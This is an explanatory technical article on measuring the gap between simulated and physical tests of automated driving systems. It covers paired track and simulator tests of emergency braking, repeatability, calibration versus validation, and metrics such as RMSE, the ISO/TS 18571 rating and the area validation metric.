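# Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap to Validate Simulation-Based Testing of Automated Driving

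## What the simulation-to-reality gap is and why it matters for driving tests

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the driving task in place of a human. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and, most often, in simulators, which are programs that compute a virtual road, its traffic, and the car's sensor readings and motion. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between the results of a simulated test and those of the corresponding physical test. If a simulated car stops two metres short of a pedestrian, and the real car in the same situation stops half a metre short of a dummy, the gap in stopping position is 1.5 metres. Engineers measure the simulation-to-reality gap most directly with a paired test, in which they run the same scenario both physically and in simulation.

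The same problem arises for driver assistance functions, such as automatic emergency braking or adaptive cruise control, where a human remains responsible for driving. Much of the research on the gap uses these functions because they are simpler to test.

### Why road driving is not enough

Fatal crashes are frequent in total and very rare per mile. In the United States 32,719 people died in road crashes in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show that their rate is no higher than that. Let R be the probability of completing one mile without a fatality. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then complete n miles without a fatality with probability Rⁿ. Once n is so large that this probability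 has fallen to 5%, a clean record supports the claim with 95% confidence. For a confidence level C the distance is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the minimum, because any death during the test would increase the required mileage. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die if its fatality rate matched that of human drivers.

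These distances were far out of reach in 2016 but are less so now. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. Waymo finds 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, which is strong evidence about injuries. The record does not answer the question about deaths, because Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and because the formula assumes a constant failure rate while the company's software and territory have changed over the years. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also cautioned that the record covers only urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand.

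More important than any of this, a company collects such miles after it has put the cars on the road, so they cannot inform the decision to do so. Waymo describes the data as "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by its safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Schütt, Steimle and colleagues also point out in *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing* that under a purely distance-based approach, the whole test drive has to start again whenever the system changes, as it does with new software.

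Simulation covers much of what remains. It can repeat a dangerous situation at will and run thousands of variants in parallel without putting anyone at risk. Waymo (2026) calls it one of three pillars of its approach to safety and uses a generative model to produce events as rare as a tornado or an elephant on the road. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) repeats the company's own February 2026 figures of nearly 200 million miles on the road and billions in virtual worlds. However, those virtual miles cannot simply go into the formula above, because it assumes miles like those the car will drive in service. How much a simulated mile counts depends on the simulation-to-reality gap.

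### From scenario to motion and back

A simulated test begins with a scenario, which describes the road, the conditions, the road users and how they move. For example, a car might be travelling at 50 km/h at dusk when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. A road-user model moves the pedestrian, either along a fixed path or by a rule for reacting to the car. A sensor model then turns the virtual scene into the data that a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or a radar would output.

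The driving software receives these data. In a conventional design, its perception part identifies the pedestrian and the van, its localization part estimates the car's position and state, its planning part chooses a path and speed, and its control part issues steering, brake and throttle commands. Some newer systems replace several of these parts with a single neural network. An actuator model converts the brake command into braking force, usually after a short delay, and a vehicle model computes the car's motion from that force, the car's mass and the grip of its tyres. The simulator moves the car to its new position, the sensor model computes the next image from there, and the cycle repeats until the car stops or hits something. All the models, the software and the interfaces between them make up the virtual toolchain.

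An error can enter at any of these steps or in the connections between them. Schütt and colleagues ran one intersection scenario ten times in each of several set-ups, using two simulators, CARLA and CarMaker, and two driving functions. They took the first run of each set-up as the reference and measured how far the later trajectories departed from it. In one CARLA run with an externally connected driving function, the car left its course and drove in a circle in the intersection. In CarMaker, the same function stayed within their threshold in every run. They suspected the function, its controller or the message interface, and said they knew of no established method for validating the coupling between models. The experiment compared simulations only with one another, so it measured repeatability rather than the gap, but the gap is harder to measure when a simulator's results vary between runs.

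In an open-loop test, the software processes a fixed recording, so its brake command does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the command slows the car and so changes what the sensors register next. A recording is enough to test whether a detector picks out the pedestrian, but testing whether the car stops in time requires a closed loop, where small errors can grow. If the simulated brakes respond slightly too early, the car is further back and slower in the next image than it would be in reality, and the software may issue a different command. After a few seconds, the simulated run may have little in common with the real one.

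Testers also replace parts of the toolchain with real ones. The usual names describe how far they have gone:

| Set-up | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; the driving logic is itself a computational model | Everything |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Sensors, vehicle and surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | A physical component, such as the control computer | The component's inputs or surroundings |
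| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole vehicle | Some or all of the surroundings, such as the traffic |

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that the labels do not settle which components are real. A real car on a real track, for example, may be braking for a simulated pedestrian. The team prefers to record six components separately: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localization, actuation (including the vehicle's motion), and the control computer with its software.

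### Fidelity depends on the purpose

Four words that people often use interchangeably have different meanings here. Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of what it represents. Realism is a broader resemblance to real scenes and behaviour, and often means only that a picture looks right to a person. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits measurements. Validation means checking the model, for a stated use, against measurements not used in calibration.

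To calibrate a brake model, an engineer tunes its delay and force until simulated stops from 50 km/h match a set of measured ones. This match is little evidence that the model is accurate, because the tuning was meant to produce it. To validate the model, the engineer checks whether it also predicts measured stops from 80 km/h. If it does, there is some evidence that the model is adequate at that speed too. Schütt and colleagues add verification, the check that the programmers have built the model correctly from its specification. A model can pass that check even if its equations are unsuitable for the job.

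"Chosen properties" is the important part of the definition of fidelity, because the properties a simulator must reproduce depend on what is being tested. The driving function in Schütt and colleagues' running example avoids collisions at urban intersections. Its input is a list of objects that other software has already extracted from the sensor data, and its output is a path with target speeds. A simulator could represent the pedestrian as a plain grey box for this test, because the function never receives an image. All that matters is where the box is, how it moves and how the car responds to commands. The same simulator would not work for testing a camera-based pedestrian detector, which works on pixels, because the box has no face, clothing or shadow. Whether the detector finds the box has no bearing on whether it would find a real pedestrian. It is just as easy to make the opposite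 mistake and trust a simulator's vehicle motion because its images are near-photographic, when its tyres may grip far too well.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. They, too, judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose, since one adequate for testing planning or control might be unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. Calling a simulator "validated" is therefore not very informative unless the use is named. The practitioners considered perception particularly hard to test because lighting, shadows, materials and reflections are costly or difficult to reproduce, and because perception errors carry through to planning and control.

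### False confidence and false alarms

When nobody has measured the gap, a test verdict (pass or fail under a stated criterion) can be wrong in two ways. A simulator that makes driving easier than it is in reality produces false confidence. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the car stops in time for every virtual pedestrian, and the engineers never learn that the real car would have hit some of them. A simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that do not occur in reality. A detector may miss a virtual pedestrian only because the rendered clothing looks unlike anything in its training images, and engineers may then spend weeks on a defect that exists only in the simulator.

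False confidence is more dangerous than false alarms because it leaves real failures undiscovered until a physical test or a crash exposes them. False alarms waste money and time, and a team that meets many of them may start to dismiss real failures as artefacts. One simulator can cause both problems if its tyres are too good and its pedestrians too crude. A blanket safety margin reduces false confidence but adds false alarms. If testers require the simulated car to stop with a metre to spare, they will catch some failures they would have missed, but they will also reject some cars that would have stopped safely. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept stricter criteria where false confidence has the worse consequences, provided testers also report the extra false alarms.

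The size of a discrepancy does not show how much harm it does. A large improvement in image quality may leave the car's behaviour unchanged. At 50 km/h, a timing error of only a tenth of a second corresponds to 1.4 metres of travel, which is enough to change the verdict if the car stops one metre from the pedestrian, but not if it stops ten metres away.

### What research and practice have covered

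In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched for English-language research on the gap published since 2018 and found 4,195 publications. After removing those without verifiable peer review and screening the rest, they kept 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap in ADS testing. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and only 56 are limited to measuring it. This balance matters because an improved simulator may still not be good enough, and the only way to find out is to measure the remaining error. Fifteen of the studies that focus only on reducing the gap contain no substantive evaluation of whether they succeeded.

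Studies of the gap tend to measure it narrowly. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the metrics relevant to how closely simulation matches reality into four families: sensor and perception data (107 studies), the driving system's behaviour (96), vehicle dynamics (37) and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies use metrics from more than one family, and three use all four. A flaw in a simulated image matters to a safety test only if it changes how the car drives and that change affects the outcome, so a study that compares only images cannot show whether the flaw matters. Even the 61 studies may not show this, because reporting metrics from two families does not establish that a difference in one causes a difference in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had established such a link.

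No study in the collection has localization as its aspect of the gap, although seven list it among their more specific research targets. Perception is the sole aspect in 84. The omission of localization is strange because a real car's estimate of its own position is always somewhat wrong, and the error affects everything the planning software computes from that estimate. A simulator that supplies a perfect position removes a source of failure that the real car will have.

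These counts cover publications, so they provide little evidence of how well any method works, and they leave out what companies do internally. Interviews by Song and colleagues offer some evidence of company practice, but the researchers found seven of the nine participants through existing contacts, and all nine described their own practice from memory. Two participants explained that companies move tests into simulation because physical testing is expensive, slow and potentially hazardous, but keep physical tests for questions about hardware, communication delays and sensors.

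One participant said that a neural network may behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it to run on the car's limited computer, so a simulation using the original network tests a slightly different network from the one that drives the car. Better graphics would not fix this discrepancy. Participants knew of ways to narrow such differences, including repeating the simulation after the conversion and using newer rendering techniques built from real images. But they had no established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is realistic enough, and two of them found it hard to justify a simulator's fidelity in a safety argument for a system that relies on machine learning.

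## How the same test is run on a track and in a simulator

In a simple paired test of automatic emergency braking, a car approaches a stationary dummy car at 50 km/h, and its software should stop it before the two touch. Each step, from preparing the track to comparing the results, can add differences unrelated to the simulator's models, so a careless design can make the simulator look better or worse than it is.

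PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, documented the track half of such tests in detail. Its partners were working out how authorities could test and approve automated vehicles that rely on AI. One partner, the vehicle-testing company UTAC, ran its tests at Montlhéry, south of Paris.

### Preparing the track and its virtual copy

The track test and the simulation must use the same approach speed, target position and road surface. In *Approval Procedure for Controlled Environment Test Equipment*, Regnier, Boudali and colleagues list the track requirements for emergency-braking tests set by a UN regulation and by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. The surface must be dry, with a steady slope of at most 1% and a peak braking coefficient above 0.9. This coefficient is the largest braking force that a standard test tyre can produce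 on the surface, divided by the load on the tyre. A car on such a track can slow down at roughly 9 m/s², so it needs 10.7 metres to stop from 50 km/h once its brakes are fully on. An uphill slope of 1% shortens the stop by about 12 centimetres, so if the simulated track is flat, the two results will differ by that much even with perfect brake and tyre models.

What surveyors must measure depends on the test. Slope, grip, lane position and the target's location are enough for a braking-only test, but a camera test also needs road markings, buildings and surface textures. Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, in *Proofs-of-Concept Final Report*, describe modelling Transpolis, a PRISSMA test track, as long and resource-consuming. Some properties have no agreed measure. For example, Regnier and colleagues found no official metric for how worn a road marking is.

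The track and simulator tests also have to use the same version of the driving software. *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, by Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, describes how UTAC retested a prototype Renault Zoe in 2024 after its developers had improved its perception. In scenarios repeated from 2023, the car reacted differently and on the whole better. Anyone who compared the 2023 track runs with a simulation of the 2024 software would have mistaken the update for a simulator error.

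### Measuring the physical run

On the track, a robot usually operates the steering wheel and pedals until the emergency braking takes over. Test protocols require the car to stay within about 10 centimetres of its planned path and 0.1 km/h of its planned speed, which Regnier and colleagues consider impossible for a human driver. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 51 km/h instead of 50 takes 43 centimetres more. An error of 0.1 km/h adds only about 4 centimetres.

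Testers then need a reference measurement, an independent record of what happened that is more accurate than the one from the car's own sensors. *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, by Régnier, Boudali and colleagues, describes UTAC's 2023 tests, in which a unit in the car combined satellite navigation with accelerometers and gyroscopes and recorded data 100 times a second. Its stated position accuracy was better than 2 centimetres, using corrections from a base station on the ground.

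The analysts extracted key performance indicators (KPIs), single numbers that summarise a run, from this record. For a collision, the KPI was the car's speed when its distance to the target reached zero, and for a successful stop, it was the remaining distance when the car's speed reached zero. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres between two records, so an analyst who takes the nearest record without interpolating can misplace the contact by far more than the instrument's own error. The choice of reference point on the car matters even more, and the simulator has to use the same point. One position column in UTAC's data is labelled "front axle" but explained as "at the bumper", and these points are well over half a metre apart on most cars.

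The reference measurement also needs checking. For PRISSMA, the French mapping institute IGN built a separate system with twelve cameras on four poles around the test area and coded markers on the car. Surveyors measured the relative positions of the fixed points to within 2 millimetres, and the cameras tracked the car to about 5 millimetres. Because this system used none of the car's navigation equipment, it could reveal errors in that equipment.

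During the full-scale test, the cameras on one pole took six images a second while the others took five. Pairing each image with the nearest in time from the other poles would have caused timing errors of up to 7 milliseconds, in which a car at 36 km/h travels 7 centimetres. The team left that pole out of the main calculation and used it to compute a second path, which mostly agreed with the first to within 2 centimetres. The system takes eight hours to set up, covers an area 50 to 100 metres across, and has no reported results in rain yet. It is therefore better suited to checking the usual instruments than to replacing them.

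### Planned or measured inputs

Testers can give the simulator either the values they planned for the track test or the values they measured during it. With planned values, the virtual car approaches at exactly 50 km/h along the centre of the lane. Comparing the results then shows how well the simulator would have predicted the test in advance, which is how developers normally use it, but some of the difference will arise because the physical run did not go exactly to plan. Using measured values removes this part of the difference, because the virtual car starts with the real car's speed and position.

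Engineers can also use measured inputs to test a single model in isolation. For example, they can feed the recorded brake command into the vehicle model and compare the simulated deceleration with the measured one. The driving software plays no part in this replay, so it cannot brake earlier or later than it did on the track. Apart from measurement error, any difference must come from the vehicle model, including its brakes and tyres. Engineers can likewise give a sensor model the recorded positions of the car and target and compare its output with the real sensor's data.

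Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) used open-loop testing for this reason in a study of camera-based object detection. They recorded the same scenario on a proving ground and in two simulators, by day, at night, in fog and in rain, and ran all the videos through the same production object detector.

Only a closed loop shows how the errors combine. Suppose the real car stops 40 centimetres short of the target, and the simulated software recognises the target 40 milliseconds later than the real software did. An open-loop test shows only the 40-millisecond delay. In closed loop, the simulated car travels another 56 centimetres before it brakes and hits the target at about 6 km/h. The result changes from pass to fail, but late recognition cannot be identified as the cause from the impact speed alone. It therefore makes sense to replay measured inputs through each model first, and to run the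 closed loop once the individual errors are known.

Other road users complicate the closed loop. *Empirical Simulation Validation* (Hungar, Temme and colleagues, 2023) compared a highly automated research car from the German Aerospace Center with its simulation. Both used the same driving software and digital map, and the simulator replayed the recorded paths of the other vehicles. In one scenario, the car had to decide whether to turn left before another vehicle reached the intersection. It turned first both on the track and in the simulator, and its two paths were nearly identical, although the sensor detections differed.

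This is encouraging, but the gap in traffic was large, so the decision was easy. With a marginal gap, the same sensor differences might have led the simulated car to wait. Replayed traffic would then have caused another problem, because a recorded vehicle cannot react. If the simulated car enters the intersection two seconds late, the other vehicle still follows its recorded path and may cause a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

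### Aligning the two runs

The track instruments and the simulator have separate clocks, so their recordings need a common zero time before they can be compared. At 50 km/h, an offset of 20 milliseconds looks like a position error of 28 centimetres. Hungar's team synchronised the vehicles with a timed start signal. Another option is to align the runs at an event, such as the car passing a line 60 metres before the target. The event must come before the behaviour under test, because aligning the runs at the start of braking, for example, would hide the error if the simulated car braked too late.

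How a comparison treats time also affects what its result means. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares four track runs of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with repeats of those runs in the LGSVL simulator. The researchers found distances of 5 to 11 between the real and simulated paths, using a measure that counts a deviation of one metre the same as a delay of one second. These figures therefore don't show whether the simulated car was metres off course or seconds late. The researchers judged the runs qualitatively similar but the simulator too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car.

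A tolerance also needs to suit the test, whatever formula produces the number. Hungar's team compared speeds over time and found that the simulated speed stayed within 1 m/s of the real one, a limit they chose as an illustration. This limit would be far too loose for the emergency-braking test, where an extra 1 m/s at the start of braking adds 1.6 metres to the stopping distance.

### Repeating the physical run

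The physical test has to be repeated because a real car does not do exactly the same thing twice. Its brakes and tyres warm up, the light changes, and its software may recognise the target one image earlier or later. Suppose ten physical runs end between 30 and 80 centimetres from the target. A simulated stop at 1.5 metres would then be evidence of an error, but one at 60 centimetres would not. More runs make the average more precise but do not reduce the spread between runs, so testers cannot expect a single simulated run to match a single physical run more closely than the physical runs match each other.

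The spread matters most near the boundary between passing and failing, where a difference of 20 centimetres in stopping distance can change the verdict. A car braking at 9 m/s² that needs 20 centimetres more road than it has will hit the target at nearly 7 km/h.

UTAC's repeated tests illustrate the limits of small samples. A Volkswagen Golf approached a dummy cyclist from behind ten times and avoided it every time. The prototype Zoe faced a crossing pedestrian dummy five times and failed once. By the same reasoning as for crash-free miles, ten passes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 74%. For four passes out of five, the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%, so a simulator's prediction of a 50% pass rate for the Zoe would be consistent with the track result.

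The Golf's clean record is partly due to the choice of scenario. UTAC first tried two scenarios with crossing pedestrians, which the Golf failed, and used only the cyclist scenario for the measured repetitions. These therefore tested repeatability where the car performed well rather than near its limits. Even so, Marliere, Habib and colleagues conclude in *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process* that none of the project's three test vehicles was perfectly repeatable.

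### Different simulated results from identical inputs

Simulated runs can also vary, even when every input is the same. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes this variation to physics calculations, image rendering, programs running in parallel and communication delays. For example, if a simulated camera image arrives just after the driving software starts a calculation, the software may use the previous image and brake later than in a run where the new image arrived in time.

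Several experiments have found the effect in driving simulators. Schütt and colleagues' runaway car in CARLA was an extreme case. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between CARLA tests repeated with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. It proposes that testers measure this variation by repeating a scenario many times, calculating how far each road user's position varies between runs at each moment, and taking the largest value. If that value exceeds what the test can tolerate, they control possible causes until it no longer does.

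Simulated runs of the same test can differ even when the simulator is deterministic. In the Apollo experiment, repeated simulations of one track test were much closer to one another than to the real run, but they still varied substantially. The LGSVL simulator gives identical results for identical commands, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

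In PRISSMA, Marliere and colleagues connected Openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, to the simulator SCANeR Studio. They ran a scenario in which the car follows another at 50 km/h until the lead car brakes. Across three runs with identical settings, the car's speed during the approach clearly differed, and its impact speed was lower in the best run. They concluded that the AI was not repeatable. This may be right, but the rendering engine or the purpose-built message bridge in their set-up could also have caused the variation. Feeding the same recorded images to Openpilot several times would help to separate these explanations, because any variation in its output could not come from the simulator's physics or rendering.

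Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish this variation from the gap, and a simulator can return the same wrong answer every time. The PRISSMA partners require a simulation platform to be perfectly repeatable, which helps engineers find faults because they can reproduce a failure at will. But a simulator that always stops the car at 60 centimetres cannot reproduce a spread of 30 to 80 centimetres in physical tests. To do that, testers have to deliberately vary the approach speed, grip and sensor noise by amounts measured on the track. Accidental variation from message timing is no substitute, because there is no reason to expect it to match the real car's variation in size or cause.

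### Separate runs for calibration and validation

Calibration and validation need separate physical runs because a brake model with wrong values can still match the run used to calibrate it. Suppose the real brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow the car at 9 m/s². An engineer who assumes a delay of 0.1 seconds can compensate by setting the deceleration to 8 m/s². At the calibration speed of 50 km/h, the two errors cancel, and both the real and simulated cars stop in about 13.5 metres. The errors don't cancel at other speeds. From 80 km/h, for example, the real car needs 31.9 metres and the simulated one 33.1.

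Validating the model on half of the 50 km/h runs, held back from calibration, would show only that it fits other runs at the same speed, on the same track and with the same tyres, so it would not expose this mistake. Testers therefore do better to reserve whole conditions, such as a different speed or a wet surface. If they correct the model after a poor validation result, they need new measurements to validate it again, because the runs that led to the correction have become calibration data.

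If the simulation replays the moment of braking recorded on the track, a matching stopping distance supports the vehicle model but is not evidence that the simulator can predict when the software will brake.

The choice of conditions determines the domain of validity, the range in which testers have measured the simulator's error and found it acceptable. Even a grid of five approach speeds, three sideways overlaps between car and target, and two light levels takes 150 runs with five repetitions of each combination. Regnier and colleagues put the practical limit for track tests at a few dozen. Since testers cannot run the full grid, it makes sense to concentrate on the ends of the intended range and the region where passes turn into failures, with a few runs in between to check that the error changes smoothly.

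In PRISSMA's second campaign, the testers looked for such limits. They parked a car partly on the emergency lane of a motorway, varied its overlap and angle, smeared mud on the lidar's glass, and placed a pedestrian next to the parked car. Hungar's team instead varied complexity, using seven scenarios that ranged from driving straight ahead to turning left across priority traffic. If the simulation is already wrong when the car drives straight ahead, engineers can rule out traffic as the cause.

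### What a track cannot supply

A paired test measures the difference between a simulator and a track, but a track also differs from a road. Official tests use a level surface, for example, while real roads slope sideways to drain rainwater. The targets also differ from real pedestrians and cars. UTAC's adult pedestrian is a dummy 1.80 metres tall that weighs 4 kilograms, and its car target is a soft imitation of a Ford Fiesta. For a fair comparison, the simulator should model the dummy rather than a person. Otherwise, the result mixes the simulator's error with the difference between dummies and people. But good agreement is then evidence of the simulator's accuracy only with dummies. Regnier and colleagues doubt that a small set of standard targets can represent the variety of real roads. They think this matters more for highly automated vehicles, in which AI has a much larger role, than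 it did for systems that only had to detect an obstacle and react.

Danger also limits the physical data. UTAC's test drivers could steer or brake when the system reacted too late, and the results count these interventions as failures, along with collisions. When a driver intervened, the testers recorded the speed at that moment but had no impact speed to compare with the simulation. Physical data is therefore likely to be scarcest for the worst failures. Testers can have a real car react to virtual traffic, as another PRISSMA team did with virtual trucks and buses, but then part of the physical test is simulated.

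Weather is equally difficult, because testers cannot schedule fog. PRISSMA used an indoor facility that produces it artificially. One hundred pedestrians with different clothes and accessories walked the same route in clear air and in two densities of fog, twice each by day and by night, which gave 1,200 recordings. Visibility was 23 metres in the thinner fog and 10 metres in the denser. Both fall within the densest class of the French standard for road fog, which begins below 50 metres, so the recordings provide little evidence about the thinner fog in which people usually drive.

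The simulation matched these conditions only loosely. The simulator's fog hardly thickened with distance, so the team added motionless smoke and adjusted it until it looked acceptable. The simulation also had only 36 pedestrians, none of them a copy of a real one. The experiment can therefore compare detection rates across groups of images, but not for the same pedestrian in the same fog.

Rain is even harder to match. The same rainfall can produce different amounts of spray depending on the wind and the road surface, so a rate in millimetres per hour does not fully describe the test conditions. The most accurate gauges take minutes to produce a reading, but an emergency-braking run lasts only seconds. Faster instruments measure rainfall indirectly and less accurately.

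## How the difference between real and simulated tests is turned into numbers

A paired test produces two records, one from the track and one from the simulator. Engineers can compare them moment by moment, reduce each run to a key performance indicator (KPI), or look at how the results vary over many runs. Each method discards information, so simulators with different faults can get the same score.

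### Signals over time

Suppose the track instruments and the simulator each give the car's deceleration 100 times a second. Call the N track values x₁ to x_N and the simulated values at the same moments y₁ to y_N. A common measure of their difference is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) · Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² ]

Squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large errors extra weight. Taking the root returns the result to the signal's own unit, here m/s². However, the result does not show the direction of the error or whether the error is in timing or strength.

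Simulators with the same root-mean-square error (RMSE) in deceleration can have different errors in stopping distance. For a car that slows at 9 m/s² from 50 km/h, three simulator faults each give an RMSE of 2.0 m/s² over the first second of braking: brakes that respond 0.05 seconds late, brakes that are 2 m/s² too weak, and brakes that are 2 m/s² too strong. The late brakes add 0.7 metres to the simulated stopping distance and the weak brakes add 3.1 metres. The strong brakes shorten it by 1.9 metres, which makes the car look safer than it is.

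It is hard to guess from a measure's formula how it will behave on a particular problem, so *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) recommends putting faults of known size into a model and recording how each measure changes. In the braking example, the RMSE doubles when the weakness of the brakes doubles, but the delay has to grow fourfold, to 0.2 seconds, to double the RMSE, so a limit on RMSE is relatively loose for long delays.

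Correlation measures whether two signals rise and fall together:

ρ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The bars stand for averages, and ρ runs from −1 to 1. The formula removes each signal's average and scale, so a simulator whose brakes were always half as strong as the real ones would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Correlation therefore helps find time shifts but provides almost no evidence that the simulated braking is strong enough.

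### The ISO rating

ISO's *Road vehicles — Objective rating metric for non-ambiguous signals* (2024), better known by its number, ISO/TS 18571, combines four comparisons in one rating from 0 to 1. The International Organization for Standardization aimed it at vehicle safety work, in which engineers compare measured and simulated forces, moments and accelerations. The rating is

R = 0.4 Z + 0.2 P + 0.2 M + 0.2 S

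Z is the corridor score. It uses two bands around the track signal, whose half-widths a and b are 5% and 50% of the signal's peak. At each moment, a simulated value scores 1 inside the inner band and 0 outside the outer one. In between it scores

Z(t) = [ (b − |x(t) − y(t)|) / (b − a) ]²

and Z is the average over the whole window of comparison.

To find the phase score P, the software slides the simulated curve in time until its correlation with the track curve is highest. It keeps that shift for the other two scores. For the magnitude score M, it also uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis locally to line up peaks and valleys, and then measures the remaining difference. For the slope score S, it compares how steeply the two curves rise and fall, after smoothing over nine points.

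The last column of the table gives the scores for a simulator whose brakes are a fifth too weak, at 7.2 m/s² instead of 9. The window starts 0.2 seconds before braking from 50 km/h and ends when the first of the two cars stops.

| Part | Weight | Score reaches zero when | Score with brakes a fifth too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (Z) | 0.4 | The curves differ by half the track signal's peak | 0.51 |
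| Phase (P) | 0.2 | The best shift is 20% of the window | 1.00 |
| Magnitude (M) | 0.2 | The remaining difference is 50% of the track signal | 0.60 |
| Slope (S) | 0.2 | The slopes differ by twice the size of the track signal's slopes | 0.90 |

The overall rating is 0.70. ISO grades anything above 0.94 as excellent, above 0.80 as good and above 0.58 as fair, so this simulator is fair, although its car needs 2.7 metres more than the real one to stop. A simulator with brakes a fifth too strong would get almost the same rating, 0.71, but its car would stop 1.8 metres too early. Like RMSE, the rating does not show the direction of the error.

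The choice of window also affects the rating. If the window starts 3 seconds before braking instead of 0.2, the rating of the simulator with weak brakes rises to 0.82, which counts as "good", because neither car is braking during the added time and the curves agree perfectly there. A longer window also raises the phase score for the same delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds scores 0.75 in a two-second window and 0.90 in a five-second one. Two ratings are comparable only if the testers used the same window.

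Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) applies the rating to emergency braking. It shifts the simulated run so that the real and simulated cars begin braking at the same moment, then starts the window 0.2 seconds before that moment. This alignment hides late braking, so the protocol compares the time to collision (TTC) at the start of braking separately. Its provisional limit for the rating is 0.5, which ISO grades as poor and describes as "almost no correlation".

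That description may be too harsh for emergency braking. ISO chose its settings partly so that the scores would match experts' opinions of how well curves agree, and validated the rating on crash-test signals. The grades may therefore not carry over to a braking manoeuvre, and "good" may not mean a small error in stopping distance.

*Knowledge-based model validation* (2024) proposes an alternative to fixed weights. Experts compare pairs of measured and simulated signals and judge whether each simulation is sufficient. A regression model then learns to predict their judgement from several common measures, with a confidence for each prediction. This adapts the score to the application, but its quality depends on how well the experts can tell which discrepancies matter. If they judge curves by eye without knowing the effect on the stopping distance, the regression will reproduce their mistakes.

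### Single results

A KPI such as impact speed is closer to what a safety test is about. Euro NCAP defines the error as

KPI error = physical KPI − simulated KPI

The signed error keeps the direction of the difference, but the meaning of the sign depends on the KPI. A negative error in the remaining distance means the real car stopped closer to the target than the simulated one, so the simulator was too optimistic. For impact speed, a positive error means the simulator was too optimistic.

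KPIs can also respond very unevenly to the same fault. If a car braking at 9 m/s² stops just as it touches the target, another 6 centimetres of stopping distance would raise its impact speed from zero to 1 m/s. If the car already hits the target at 10 m/s, raising the impact speed by 1 m/s takes another 1.2 metres. Euro NCAP's provisional tolerances are 1 metre for remaining distance and 1 m/s for impact speed. Near the boundary between stopping and hitting, the speed tolerance is therefore about eighteen times as strict as the distance tolerance.

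A percentage error isn't useful when the KPI can be close to zero. If the real distance is 10 centimetres and the simulated distance is 30, the error is 200%, but if they are 3.0 and 3.2 metres, it is about 7%, although the simulation is off by 20 centimetres in both cases.

A matching KPI may also hide faults that cancel each other out, like those of the brake model that responded too early and then braked too weakly. Such faults would show up in the signals over time, so it is worth comparing both the signals and the KPI.

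### The area between two distributions

With repeated runs, engineers have two collections of results to compare. Suppose a real car stops 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 metres from the target in five runs, and the simulated car stops at 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 metres. The cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of real runs with a gap of x or less, and G(x) is the same share for the simulated runs. At 1.3 metres, for example, F is 0.6 and G is 0. The area validation metric is the area between the two curves:

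d = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

When both collections have the same number of runs, an easier way to calculate it is to sort each collection, subtract the real value from the simulated one at each rank, and average the absolute differences.

| Rank | Real gap (m) | Simulated gap (m) | Difference (m) | Difference after removing the bias (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
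| 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average of absolute values | | | **0.28** | **0.16** |

The area metric is 0.28 metres. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg recommend the metric in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, partly because it has the same unit as the quantity being compared, so engineers can interpret it. It also has no settings that an analyst could adjust to get a preferred result. With one real run and one simulated run, it equals the ordinary difference between them.

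The area doesn't show whether the simulated results are higher or lower than the real ones. When the two distributions don't overlap, it also doesn't measure how much the simulated results vary. For example, if every simulated run ended exactly 3.0 metres from the target, the area would be 1.6 metres, and it would still be 1.6 metres if the simulated runs were spread evenly from 2.5 to 3.5 metres.

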